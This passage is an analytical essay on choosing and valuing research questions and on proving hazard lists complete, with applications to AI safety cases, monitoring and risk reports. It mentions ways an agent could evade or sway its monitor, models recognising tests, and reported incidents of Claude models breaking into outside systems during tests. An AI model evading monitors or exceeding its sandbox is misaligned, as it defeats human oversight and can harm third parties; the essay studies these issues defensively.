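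Researchers could investigate this more directly than Crenson could investigate Gary. Nobody can rerun the town's history without US Steel, but researchers can run the same agent many times with different instructions and reading material, and compare the questions it proposes. Fujimura's agents already changed topics when a sentence of their instructions changed. If an agent proposes studies of a whole class of models only after reading outside critics, that would be some evidence that its usual reading had kept it from proposing them. The comparison can't reveal a question that no version of the agent proposes.

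Lukes also considers who is responsible when nobody intended the result. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if it didn't know of the danger, provided it could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. By this standard, the developer of an AI researcher would be responsible for the questions it passes over if the developer could have discovered the pattern and didn't look.

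## Can a check show that a result matters?

Most unanswered questions are not worth anyone's time, so researchers have to judge which answers would matter as well as find questions that nobody has studied. If they judge wrongly, they can do careful work that helps nobody.

Statistics textbooks warn against two errors: finding an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) adds a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". In one of its examples, an engineer brought a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes and asked how to estimate the average and spread, given that the method could not detect particles smaller than 0.7. The statistician gave the engineer a paper on exactly that problem.

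The 19 numbers on the list were cut-off sizes, not the sizes of 19 particles. The engineer had let the material settle in a liquid and measured, at various times, what percentage of the particles were larger than a given cut-off. The average of the cut-offs would therefore have mainly reflected when the engineer took the readings. The two of them discovered this only because one figure in the calculation fell far outside the range of a printed table.

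Kimball blamed such errors on poor communication and thought that persistent questioning would prevent most of them. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* gives another cause, arguing that statisticians often replace the researcher's question with one that is easier to handle mathematically.

Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, treat this error as the probability of having solved the wrong problem. Scientists can choose a test that limits false positives to 5%, but to limit this error the same way, they would first have to know which problem was the right one.

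A developer could easily make the same mistake with AI agents. It might want to know whether its next model will deceive people, but ask the agents for a method that improves scores on a deception benchmark. The agents could then produce a very good method without answering the developer's question.

### Where significance comes from

Kimball's engineer at least had a definite problem in mind, but a whole field needs some account of what makes one question more worthwhile than another. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave one in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), and *Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus, 2008) explains and partly defends his account.

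Kitcher argues that questions matter only in relation to what people care about. Leading to further truths is not enough to make a truth significant. As Magnus points out, a truth that helps someone catalogue trivia is not important for that reason. The further truths have to matter too, and we would still need to explain why they do.

Many questions matter because of other questions. Kitcher represents this with a significance graph, which can also include claims, techniques and equipment. An arrow from one question to another means that the second matters because of the first. For example, doctors once studied how syphilis varied with climate and season because they wanted to know its cause, and they wanted to know the cause so that they could keep people healthy. When scientists discovered the bacterium responsible, the climate question lost its significance, although the data were as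 accurate as before.

The questions at the top of a graph must get their significance from somewhere else. Some get it from practical aims, such as health. Others get it from curiosity, as when a child sees a dinosaur skeleton and wants to know what the animal was like. Kitcher thinks both sources count, so research can be significant without being useful.

A graph shows that a project matters but not how much, and different people would start from different questions. Kitcher therefore imagines an ideal discussion. Members of a community learn about one another's interests and vote on their priorities. Experts identify projects that could serve those priorities and estimate the likely results, and the community votes on how to divide the effort. After the research, it decides how to use the findings. Science is "well-ordered" if its resources go where this discussion would have sent them,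 however that comes about. Kitcher does not suggest actually holding such meetings.

Philosophers have objected to Kitcher's standard of well-ordered science. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that there is no reason to adopt it. Magnus thinks the standard can't produce a precise agenda for basic research, because so much depends on what people happen to be curious about.

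Magnus's objection is less serious for alignment because most of the important questions there have a practical purpose. But people can disagree about the purpose. A company deciding when to release a model may rank the questions differently from the people the model could harm, just as regulators and refinery neighbours wanted different measurements of the air.

### A significance graph for one alignment result

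In an experiment from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent studied the personas, or characters, that a language model can take on. It came across a small result about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers misbehaves much more widely. When the agent trained a model only on the style of such answers, the misbehaviour did not spread.

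One could draw this graph for the result:

*Is it safe to let customers retrain a model on their own data?*
*→ When does narrow training make a model misbehave widely?*
*→ Does the harmful content cause this, or the style?*
*→ What happens if the model learns only the style?*

Anyone could check the answer to the last question by repeating the experiment, but that would not test the arrows, which are separate claims. One of the agent's AI reviewers objected that it is almost true by definition that training a model on a harmless tone will not lead to harmful actions. If that criticism applies here, the experiment provides little evidence about the cause of emergent misalignment, even if its result is correct.

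The result could also stop mattering even if it remained true. If the company decided not to let customers retrain its models, or found an easy test that caught the misbehaviour whatever its cause, it would have much less reason to care about style.

When the top question is a single decision, one can sometimes calculate what an answer is worth. Suppose that releasing a safe model gains a company 10 units, releasing a dangerous one costs 100, and keeping the model back gains nothing. If the chance of danger is 5%, the expected value of release is

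*0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.*

A study that was certain to reveal any danger would let the company avoid the loss, raising the expected value to 9.5, so the study would be worth 5. Release is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is below about 9%, so a study that could move the estimate only to 3% or 8% would not change the decision. It would be worth nothing for this purpose, however rigorous it was.

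In a sense, then, another researcher could check whether a result matters by going through this calculation and looking for mistakes. But the researcher would have to accept the company's view of what counts as a gain and its guess about the chance of danger. The calculation would also undervalue a study of a danger that the 5% figure didn't include.

### Can anyone judge importance in advance?

A more basic objection is that nobody can predict what an answer will be useful for. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a well-known version of this argument in *The Republic of Science* (1962). In January 1945, someone on a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what practical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic explosion, which Polanyi regarded as an application of the theory, came a few months later.

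Polanyi thought that scientists routinely judge the importance of work in their own and neighbouring fields, but that no central authority understands enough of science to do it for everyone. He compared research to a group of people assembling an enormous jigsaw. If one person directs the rest, the group can do no better than that person. The group does best when each person can see what the others are doing and looks for the next piece that fits.

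Many mathematical results have found unexpected uses. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, mentions that knot theory helped biologists understand how enzymes untangle DNA. When the AI company OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results in October 2026, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was unimpressed by the complaint. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no direct practical uses for the results but expected that people who understood the ideas would find some.

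These examples show that research that looks useless sometimes turns out to be useful. They don't show how often, because people remember knot theory and forget the work that never found a use. Safety research also has a deadline. If a company has to decide next year whether to release a model, it can't rely on a discovery whose use will become clear in 40 years.

Polanyi's argument is still a good reason not to direct all research from one list. A laboratory could reserve part of its computing time for projects that nobody can yet connect to a decision. But leaving AI agents to choose those projects would not recreate the system Polanyi described, because it depended on thousands of scientists using their own judgement, and copies of one model may share the same judgement. The undirected agents in the experiment by Wen and colleagues drifted towards the same few ideas, so a laboratory would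 probably need different models, or people with different views, to get the benefit of independent judgement.

### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics shows the difference between a correct result and an important one most clearly, because its checks are so strong. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 open problems. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The paper rates significance, originality and practical use separately from whether a result had such a proof, since a result can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

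One theorem concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The theorem showed that none has a real part above 7/8, which no one had proved before. Leech and colleagues considered the result unprecedented in significance but of no practical value.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis itself with the help of internal Claude models (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). The October theorem covers a wider family of functions, but for the zeta function it now follows from this much stronger result. Its Lean proof is still valid, but the theorem lost some of its importance because of someone else's discovery, as the study of syphilis and climate did.

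A proof can also be valid but trivial because of how someone wrote the formal statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from a standard theorem, which says that every continuous function on a closed, bounded and non-empty set of numbers reaches a maximum. A correct translation says that there is a point where the function is at least as high as at every other point. If the translator reverses the order of "there is" and "every", the statement says that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as high. This is true of any function, because the second point can be the same as the first. Lean accepts both as properly written statements, and a proof of the second would pass the checker while showing nothing of interest.

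Even a correct formal statement may not give mathematicians what they want. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces understanding and that theorems alone are not the point. If so, the written argument matters as well as the theorem. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a Lean proof can leave the written proof unchecked. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a translation into Lean. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof of the same theorem.

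Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At one step, the Lean version proves a weaker bound than the paper states, and at another it uses a substantially different argument. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem but take no position on whether the written proof is right, so a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper still has to check it.

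### Importance by prior agreement

Mathematicians had said for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis was important, and many later results depended on it, so nobody needed a proof checker to know that it mattered. By December 2026, djbinder reports, AIs or people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. When a problem was already famous, people recognized its solution as important at once. An AI can't manipulate the problem's reputation, because people formed it before the AI found its proof.

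Lists of open problems give mathematicians something close to a check on importance. They can confirm that a theorem is true and that it answers a question from an earlier list. OpenAI took roughly this approach when it gave its model about 4,000 open problems. But such a list includes only questions that mathematicians already cared about.

AI systems have also begun to rank open problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs and combines their judgements into a list. The criteria include a problem's fame and how central it is to its field. The site describes the list as a model-based assessment, not an expert consensus. OpenAI's October release included results on 90 of the 500 listed problems.

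Alignment researchers could make a list like the mathematicians' before their agents start work, which would at least stop anyone from declaring an easy result important afterwards. Their list would be harder to use because they have no agreed test for whether a model is hiding an objective, whereas mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Testing research judgement

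If AI agents become good at these judgements, people may not have to make all of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it measures only the last two.

The researchers created eight numerically scored AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The researchers also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

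The measure is how much computing time a model needs to match a given score:

*compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time.*

If an expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

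Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions of four tasks in which Claude Opus 5.0 could not see how its work would be scored. The model had to decide for itself what counted as progress, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this could be chance, and the experts it was compared against could see their scores. But one would expect a drop if some of the model's skill depends on having a clear target.

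No major component in 540 of the models' final submissions was new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so this is no evidence that people would have done better in the time available.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less tidy problems. They used what they call a shadow evaluation, in which the researchers behind an unpublished paper give an agent their central question and grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer and has no score to improve. One question was about controlling a model's personas, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data.

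The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for computing. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken equipment and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The graders still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Each paper got 2 out of 4 for significance.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. But some conclusions went well beyond the evidence, and the agents also had trouble telling what was important. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers noticed that the agents had relied on hand-picked or artificial examples, which the experts considered a serious fault. But the reviewers listed this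 among many small complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight.

These results come from two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, which might have made them stricter. A repeat of one evaluation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Both models are now several versions old, and at the pace of improvement Jaffe and Sherburn measured, newer ones may do much better.

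Anthropic has tested a task closer to choosing a research question. Its benchmark, TASTE, has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agreed, but it estimates that a human researcher would match the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

| Test | What people supplied | What the AI had to decide | What counted as success |
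|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A question and a score | Which experiments to run and what to conclude | Reaching a score with less computing time |
| Shadow evaluations | A question | How to approach it and what would count as an answer | A good grade from the people who posed the question |
| TASTE | Two proposals | Which is better | Agreement with researchers |

### Why choosing the question is different

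In all three tests, people had already narrowed down what to study. An agent that does well on such tests could still be poor at choosing questions, and its other skills would not make up for this. Suppose 80% of an expert's questions bear on a decision, but only 30% of an agent's do. If the agent works 2.3 times as fast, it produces 2.3 × 0.3 = 0.69 useful answers in the time the expert takes to produce 0.8.

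The low cost of agents might make up for this. If each agent costs a thirtieth as much as an expert, a developer could run 30 for the same price. They would produce 69 answers, about 21 of them useful, which is far more than the expert's 0.8. But someone would have to pick out the 21 from the other 48, and checking whether the answers are correct would not help, because all 69 might be correct.

Practice also improves the two skills at different rates. Scoring a submission in TasteVal usually takes less than ten minutes, so developers can train a model on thousands of attempts at tasks like these. But researchers may not learn for years whether a question was worth asking, and they seldom find out what would have come of the questions they turned down. Choosing a question is therefore mostly what Carlsmith calls conceptual research.

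Researchers can avoid the delay by using past research. Some existing tests, which Jaffe and Sherburn mention, compare an AI's ideas with papers that later became influential. A model scores well on these tests by anticipating what the field would come to value, so it would get no credit for proposing an important question that the whole field went on to ignore.

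## Can anyone show that a list of hazards is complete?

Before a chemical plant or a reactor starts up, engineers try to list everything about it that could hurt people, because they can't wait to find out later what they overlooked. They call this step hazard identification, and the rest of the safety analysis depends on it. They then estimate how likely each listed hazard is and how much harm it would do, decide which ones need safeguards, and test whether the safeguards work.

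A hazard that is not on the list gets no estimate, no safeguard and no test, and it is left out of the calculated total risk. Suppose a team lists three hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone in a given year, and overlooks a fourth with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The team will report a total of about 3 in 10,000, but the true figure is about 13 in 10,000. Other engineers could check all three estimates and find them correct without noticing the missing hazard.

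### How engineers search

People who simply brainstorm tend to list the accidents they already worry about. A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers at the British company ICI developed in the 1960s, makes the search more systematic. A team goes through the drawings of a plant one section at a time and states what should happen in each. It then applies a fixed set of guide words to that intention, and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. The same words work for other systems, such as the log that an AI agent's monitor reads:

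| Guide word | Cooling water flowing to a tank | An agent's log going to its monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No | No water arrives | The monitor receives no log |
| Less | Too little arrives | Some of the agent's commands are missing |
| More | Too much arrives | The log is too long to read in time |
| As well as | The water carries dirt | The log also contains text meant to sway the monitor |
| Reverse | Water flows back out of the tank | The agent sees the monitor's verdicts and adapts to them |
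| Other than | A different liquid arrives | The monitor reads the log of another run |

A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks at commands. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains how to apply it. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, including the commands and feedback. For every command, they ask how it could be unsafe, and then what could cause that. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways a command can be unsafe: a controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a safe one too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

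STPA can find accidents in which nothing breaks. In an example from Thomas (2024), a landing spacecraft's computer turns off the thruster in mid-air because its internal record wrongly shows that the craft has landed. The software works as its designers intended, so engineers who looked only for faulty components would find none.

Both methods make people ask about things they would otherwise skip. But a team applies the guide words only to the parts in its drawings, and the STPA questions only to the commands in its diagram. If an AI agent can send messages to other agents and nobody drew that connection, neither method will prompt anyone to ask about it.

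It is harder to show that a list of hazards is complete than to show that one hazard exists, because completeness means that no hazard is missing. However many hazards are listed, there could be another, and a single omission would make the claim false. A further search that finds nothing new may only mean that the searchers overlooked the same things again. The claim that research covers every question behind a decision is hard to support for the same reasons.

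Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. A controller with ten on-off switches has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings, and engineers can test every one. These tests cover all the hazards that come from the settings alone, but not a fire in the controller's room.

### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers had to face this problem because they wanted to know the probability of accidents that had never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full attempt at an answer, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the work.

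Rasmussen's team drew event trees, which start with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branch according to whether each safeguard works. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, both happen about once in 100,000 years, provided the break does not also damage the cooling. The team added up the probabilities of many such sequences and estimated that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting in any year.

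Each tree starts with an event that somebody has to think of. Seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC. They concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) that nobody can make such trees complete in a mathematical sense. They thought analysts should instead give reasonable assurance that whatever the trees leave out adds little to the risk.

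Lewis described the result in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. The group praised the method and had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Overlooking an accident can only lower the estimated risk. But analysts may also overestimate the risk from the accidents they include, so the overall error could go either way.

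Six months after the review, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was shut because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. A reading from another instrument led them to think the system contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

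Rasmussen's team had partly anticipated this kind of accident. It had found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on, and a stuck valve is in effect a small leak. But risk analysts of the time mostly modelled operators who failed to act, and paid less attention to operators who did the wrong thing because of misleading instrument readings. A list can therefore include a hazard in general terms and still omit the way it happens.

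There had also been a warning eighteen months earlier, when operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made the same mistake with a stuck valve. Their reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. According to *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists (a campaign group), the NRC later reviewed 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979. It identified 169 events that had led, or could have led, to severe core damage, and judged 52 of them significant.

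The NRC no longer treats completeness as achievable. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments, the kind of analysis Rasmussen's team did. Parameter uncertainty concerns a number, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty concerns how something works, such as how people behave in an emergency. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. In a notice about the draft, the NRC included in this third kind both phenomena that nobody has recognised and known factors that analysts have no agreed way to handle.

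Analysts can give a range for a pump's failure rate and compare rival models of human behaviour, but they can't do either for a phenomenon nobody has recognised. The NRC therefore relies partly on a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action after the decision.

### When two teams search the same system

If careful teams usually produced nearly complete lists, two teams that analysed the same system should find mostly the same hazards. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) tested this at London clinics where pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, worked from the same diagram of the clinics' tasks.

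One group spent two hours on the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), which uses prompts and guide words, somewhat like HAZOP. The other spent six hours on healthcare failure mode and effects analysis (HFMEA), in which a team considers how each step could fail, and how likely and serious each failure would be.

| | SWIFT group | HFMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| The other group also found it | 17 | 16 |
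| The other group found part of it | 11 | 14 |
| The other group missed it | 33 | 42 |

The HFMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. The SWIFT group fully identified none of the 12 and missed seven altogether, including the risk that staff would record the wrong dose. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their own workshop had found the most serious hazards.

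The groups were small and nearly everyone wanted more time, so longer workshops might have produced more similar lists. But the difference in length can't explain why the six-hour group missed 33 of the risks that the two-hour group found. The difference in method doesn't fully explain the mismatch either. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two groups applied the same method to the same process and had only a few risks in common.

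Both groups also missed hazards the clinics already knew. Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, for example between a clinic and a family doctor. The diagram covered only what the clinics controlled, so these risks hardly came up. The HFMEA group discussed how well patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the format. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although the clinics take blood samples.

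Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and reconsidering the scope as the work goes on. Many analysts do neither. In *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 of the 62 studies used only one method.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how many hazards are on neither. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and then see what share of a second catch has marks.

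Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards there are, its 30 must come from a total of 50:

*total ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50.*

Between them, the teams know of 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about four remain.

Potts and colleagues used a slightly corrected version of this formula, counted each partial match as half a match, and estimated that the clinics had 190 risks in total. The two groups had found only about 110 of these between them. The estimate depends heavily on which descriptions are treated as the same risk. It would be about 150 if partial matches counted as full ones and about 260 if they did not count at all.

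The formula works if the teams search independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. It gives too low a number if the teams share blind spots. Suppose there are 100 hazards, but 50 of them involve a subject that neither team knows about. If the first team finds 80% of the other 50 and the second finds 60%, they will find 40 and 30, with 24 in common, as before. The estimate will still be 50, because it can only include hazards that the teams could have found.

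The estimate can be far too low even when the teams' blind spots are only partial. Suppose 40 of the 100 hazards are obvious, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other 60 are obscure, and each team has a 10% chance of finding any one of those. Each team will find about 42 hazards, with 33 in common, which gives an estimated total of 42 × 42 ÷ 33, or about 53. Together, the teams would know of 51 and think they had almost finished, although 49 were still missing.

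Teams that look in different places cause the opposite error. If one concentrates on machinery and the other on staff, they will find few of the same hazards and the estimate will be too high. So a large overlap does not always mean that few hazards were missed, and a small one may mean that the teams complemented each other well.

This matters for AI because developers can cheaply run many copies of one model. Suppose two copies each list 40 ways an agent could evade its monitor, with 38 in common. The estimated total is about 42, the number they have found between them. Their combined list may be complete, or both copies may have missed the same things because they learned from the same data. Running a hundred more copies could not show which is true, just as more papers that share an assumption could not test it. Different instructions might produce more varied lists, but would not add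 knowledge that the model lacks.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for unknown incidents in 2026, after Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered that the scan had missed a set of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

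Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Capture-recapture would estimate the total at 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, with none left to find.

That is reassuring, but Claude reviewed the transcripts, so they could still contain incidents of a kind Claude tends to misjudge as harmless. A search of Anthropic's own records also can't find incidents that happened elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported an incident from its testing of Claude Mythos 5.

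### Safety cases for AI

Engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide the main claim into smaller ones until each depends on evidence that someone can examine. A good safety case also records defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument.

For example, a developer might claim that its monitor will catch an agent that tries to copy itself to another computer, because the monitor caught 98 of 100 staged attempts. A critic could challenge the claim itself by describing an attempt that the monitor would miss, or challenge the evidence by showing that someone mislabelled the staged attempts. The critic could also accept the evidence but argue that a real attempt would not resemble a staged one. The developer has to answer each defeater or record it as a remaining doubt.

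This helps a decision-maker see what the argument depends on. But the list of defeaters can include only doubts that someone has raised, so nobody can show that it is complete either.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has much of this structure. It divides the argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims and lists four limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is the closest to a claim of completeness, since threat modelling means working out how a model could cause harm. Anthropic devotes about two of the report's 186 pages to it. Nobody could prove such a claim at any length, so the brevity isn't necessarily a fault. The report also includes a review by Claude, which could have the same blind spots as the models under assessment.

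Outside reviewers can raise doubts that a company has missed or underrated. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough, given that the model might recognise them as tests. In May, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research.

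Anthropic has raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report changed the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In METR's October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues also gave "low" as their best guess, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

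The reviewers worked from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This did not change their best guess, which depended mainly on what the models could do, but it gave them less reason to expect that monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved. People who have only the public report still can't examine the examples.

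METR's review was fairly light and used no evidence beyond the internal report, so it could not find weaknesses that Anthropic had missed or left out. Even with more access, reviewers cannot always reach a clear answer. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

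Engineers can accept all this and reply that a safety decision does not require a complete list. Someone deciding whether to start a reactor needs to know that the total risk, including the risk from hazards the analysts missed, is probably below some limit. Lewis and colleagues asked for much the same thing when they said the omissions should be small.

Experience can provide such a limit even if nobody knows what could cause an accident. If a system has run *n* times without an accident, and future runs will be like past ones, one can be 95% confident that the chance of an accident on each run is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 3,000 runs without an accident, the limit is 1 in 1,000, and it covers hazards that nobody has listed. But for rare accidents, this takes a very long time. To confirm the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure of 1 in 20,000, the industry would need about 60,000 reactor-years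 without a core melt, which would take 100 reactors 600 years.

A barrier can also prevent harm from causes that nobody foresaw. The concrete building around the Three Mile Island reactor kept in most of the radioactive material, although its designers had not planned for that series of mistakes. A developer can likewise prevent many kinds of harm, without having to list them, by running an AI agent on computers with no internet connection. But the barrier can fail in a way that nobody expects. The Claude models that broke into outside systems were working in tests that were designed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them.

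The engineers' reply therefore holds best when people notice and survive small failures, the system changes slowly, and no single mistake can defeat every barrier. Leike's case for improving safeguards with each release depends on much the same conditions, and many AI faults meet them.

Catastrophic misalignment meets these conditions less well. A new model differs from the old one, so the old model's record may not apply to it. Nuclear analysts can look up how often pumps fail, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control.

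Monitoring and correction also depend on how quickly people notice what is wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic revised its assessment of one chemical and biological weapons risk after it discovered an eleven-month-old gap in a classifier, a program that flags dangerous material.

METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low does not require a complete list of faults. A model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever faults its developers have overlooked. But this argument depends on testers not having underestimated the model, and it gets weaker as models become more capable. Developers then have to rely more on safeguards and alignment training, which contributed little to METR's confidence that the risk was low.

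## How can neglected questions be found and counted?

Nobody can show that a list of questions is complete, but people can count how much research each question on it has received. The count alone doesn't show neglect, because calling a question neglected means comparing the research on it with some standard of need. Twelve papers on a disease may be plenty if it is mild and rare, but far too few if it kills a million people a year. Campaigners who complain of undone science use their own judgement as the standard. Researchers have tried several other standards, and these point to different gaps.

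### Research and the burden of disease

Health researchers often measure need in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. To see whether a disease gets its share of attention, one can calculate

*ratio = share of all research ÷ share of all DALYs.*

A ratio below 1 means the disease gets less research than its burden would suggest. In 2019, respiratory infections and tuberculosis caused about 8% of the world's DALYs but were the subject of only 3% of disease research, according to *Global distribution of research efforts* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025). That gives a ratio of 3 ÷ 8, or about 0.4. By 2021, Covid-19, which belongs to the same category, had raised the category's share of DALYs to 16%. The category's share of research had risen to between 12% and 14%, giving a ratio of roughly 0.8 or 0.9.

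Schmallenbach and colleagues linked 8.6 million papers to 16 categories of disease and found that the overall mismatch between research and disease burden halved between 1999 and 2019. The share of research on each category hardly changed, but the burden of infections and other diseases of poor regions fell, which brought the overall pattern of disease closer to what scientists were already studying. The ratio of research to burden can therefore improve even if no scientist changes topic.

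Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014), in *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, compared about 3.8 million papers with the burden of 111 conditions. A condition's global burden explained none of the variation in how many papers it received, but the size of the market for treating it explained some of it. They estimated market size from the condition's burden and the average income in each country. A market larger by $10 billion was associated with about 3% to 5% more papers the next year.

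Researchers tend to study the diseases of their own country, and those in rich countries publish most of the research. The world can therefore neglect a disease even when each country responds sensibly to its own needs. Evans and colleagues think the market is probably not the root cause of such neglect, even though it looks like the work of sponsors.

It isn't obvious that research on a disease should be proportional to its burden, but one possible reason is that research has diminishing returns. Suppose that every doubling of the research on a disease removes the same fraction of its burden, whatever the disease. The benefit of one more paper is then proportional to the burden divided by the number of papers, so it is greatest for the diseases with the fewest papers relative to their burden.

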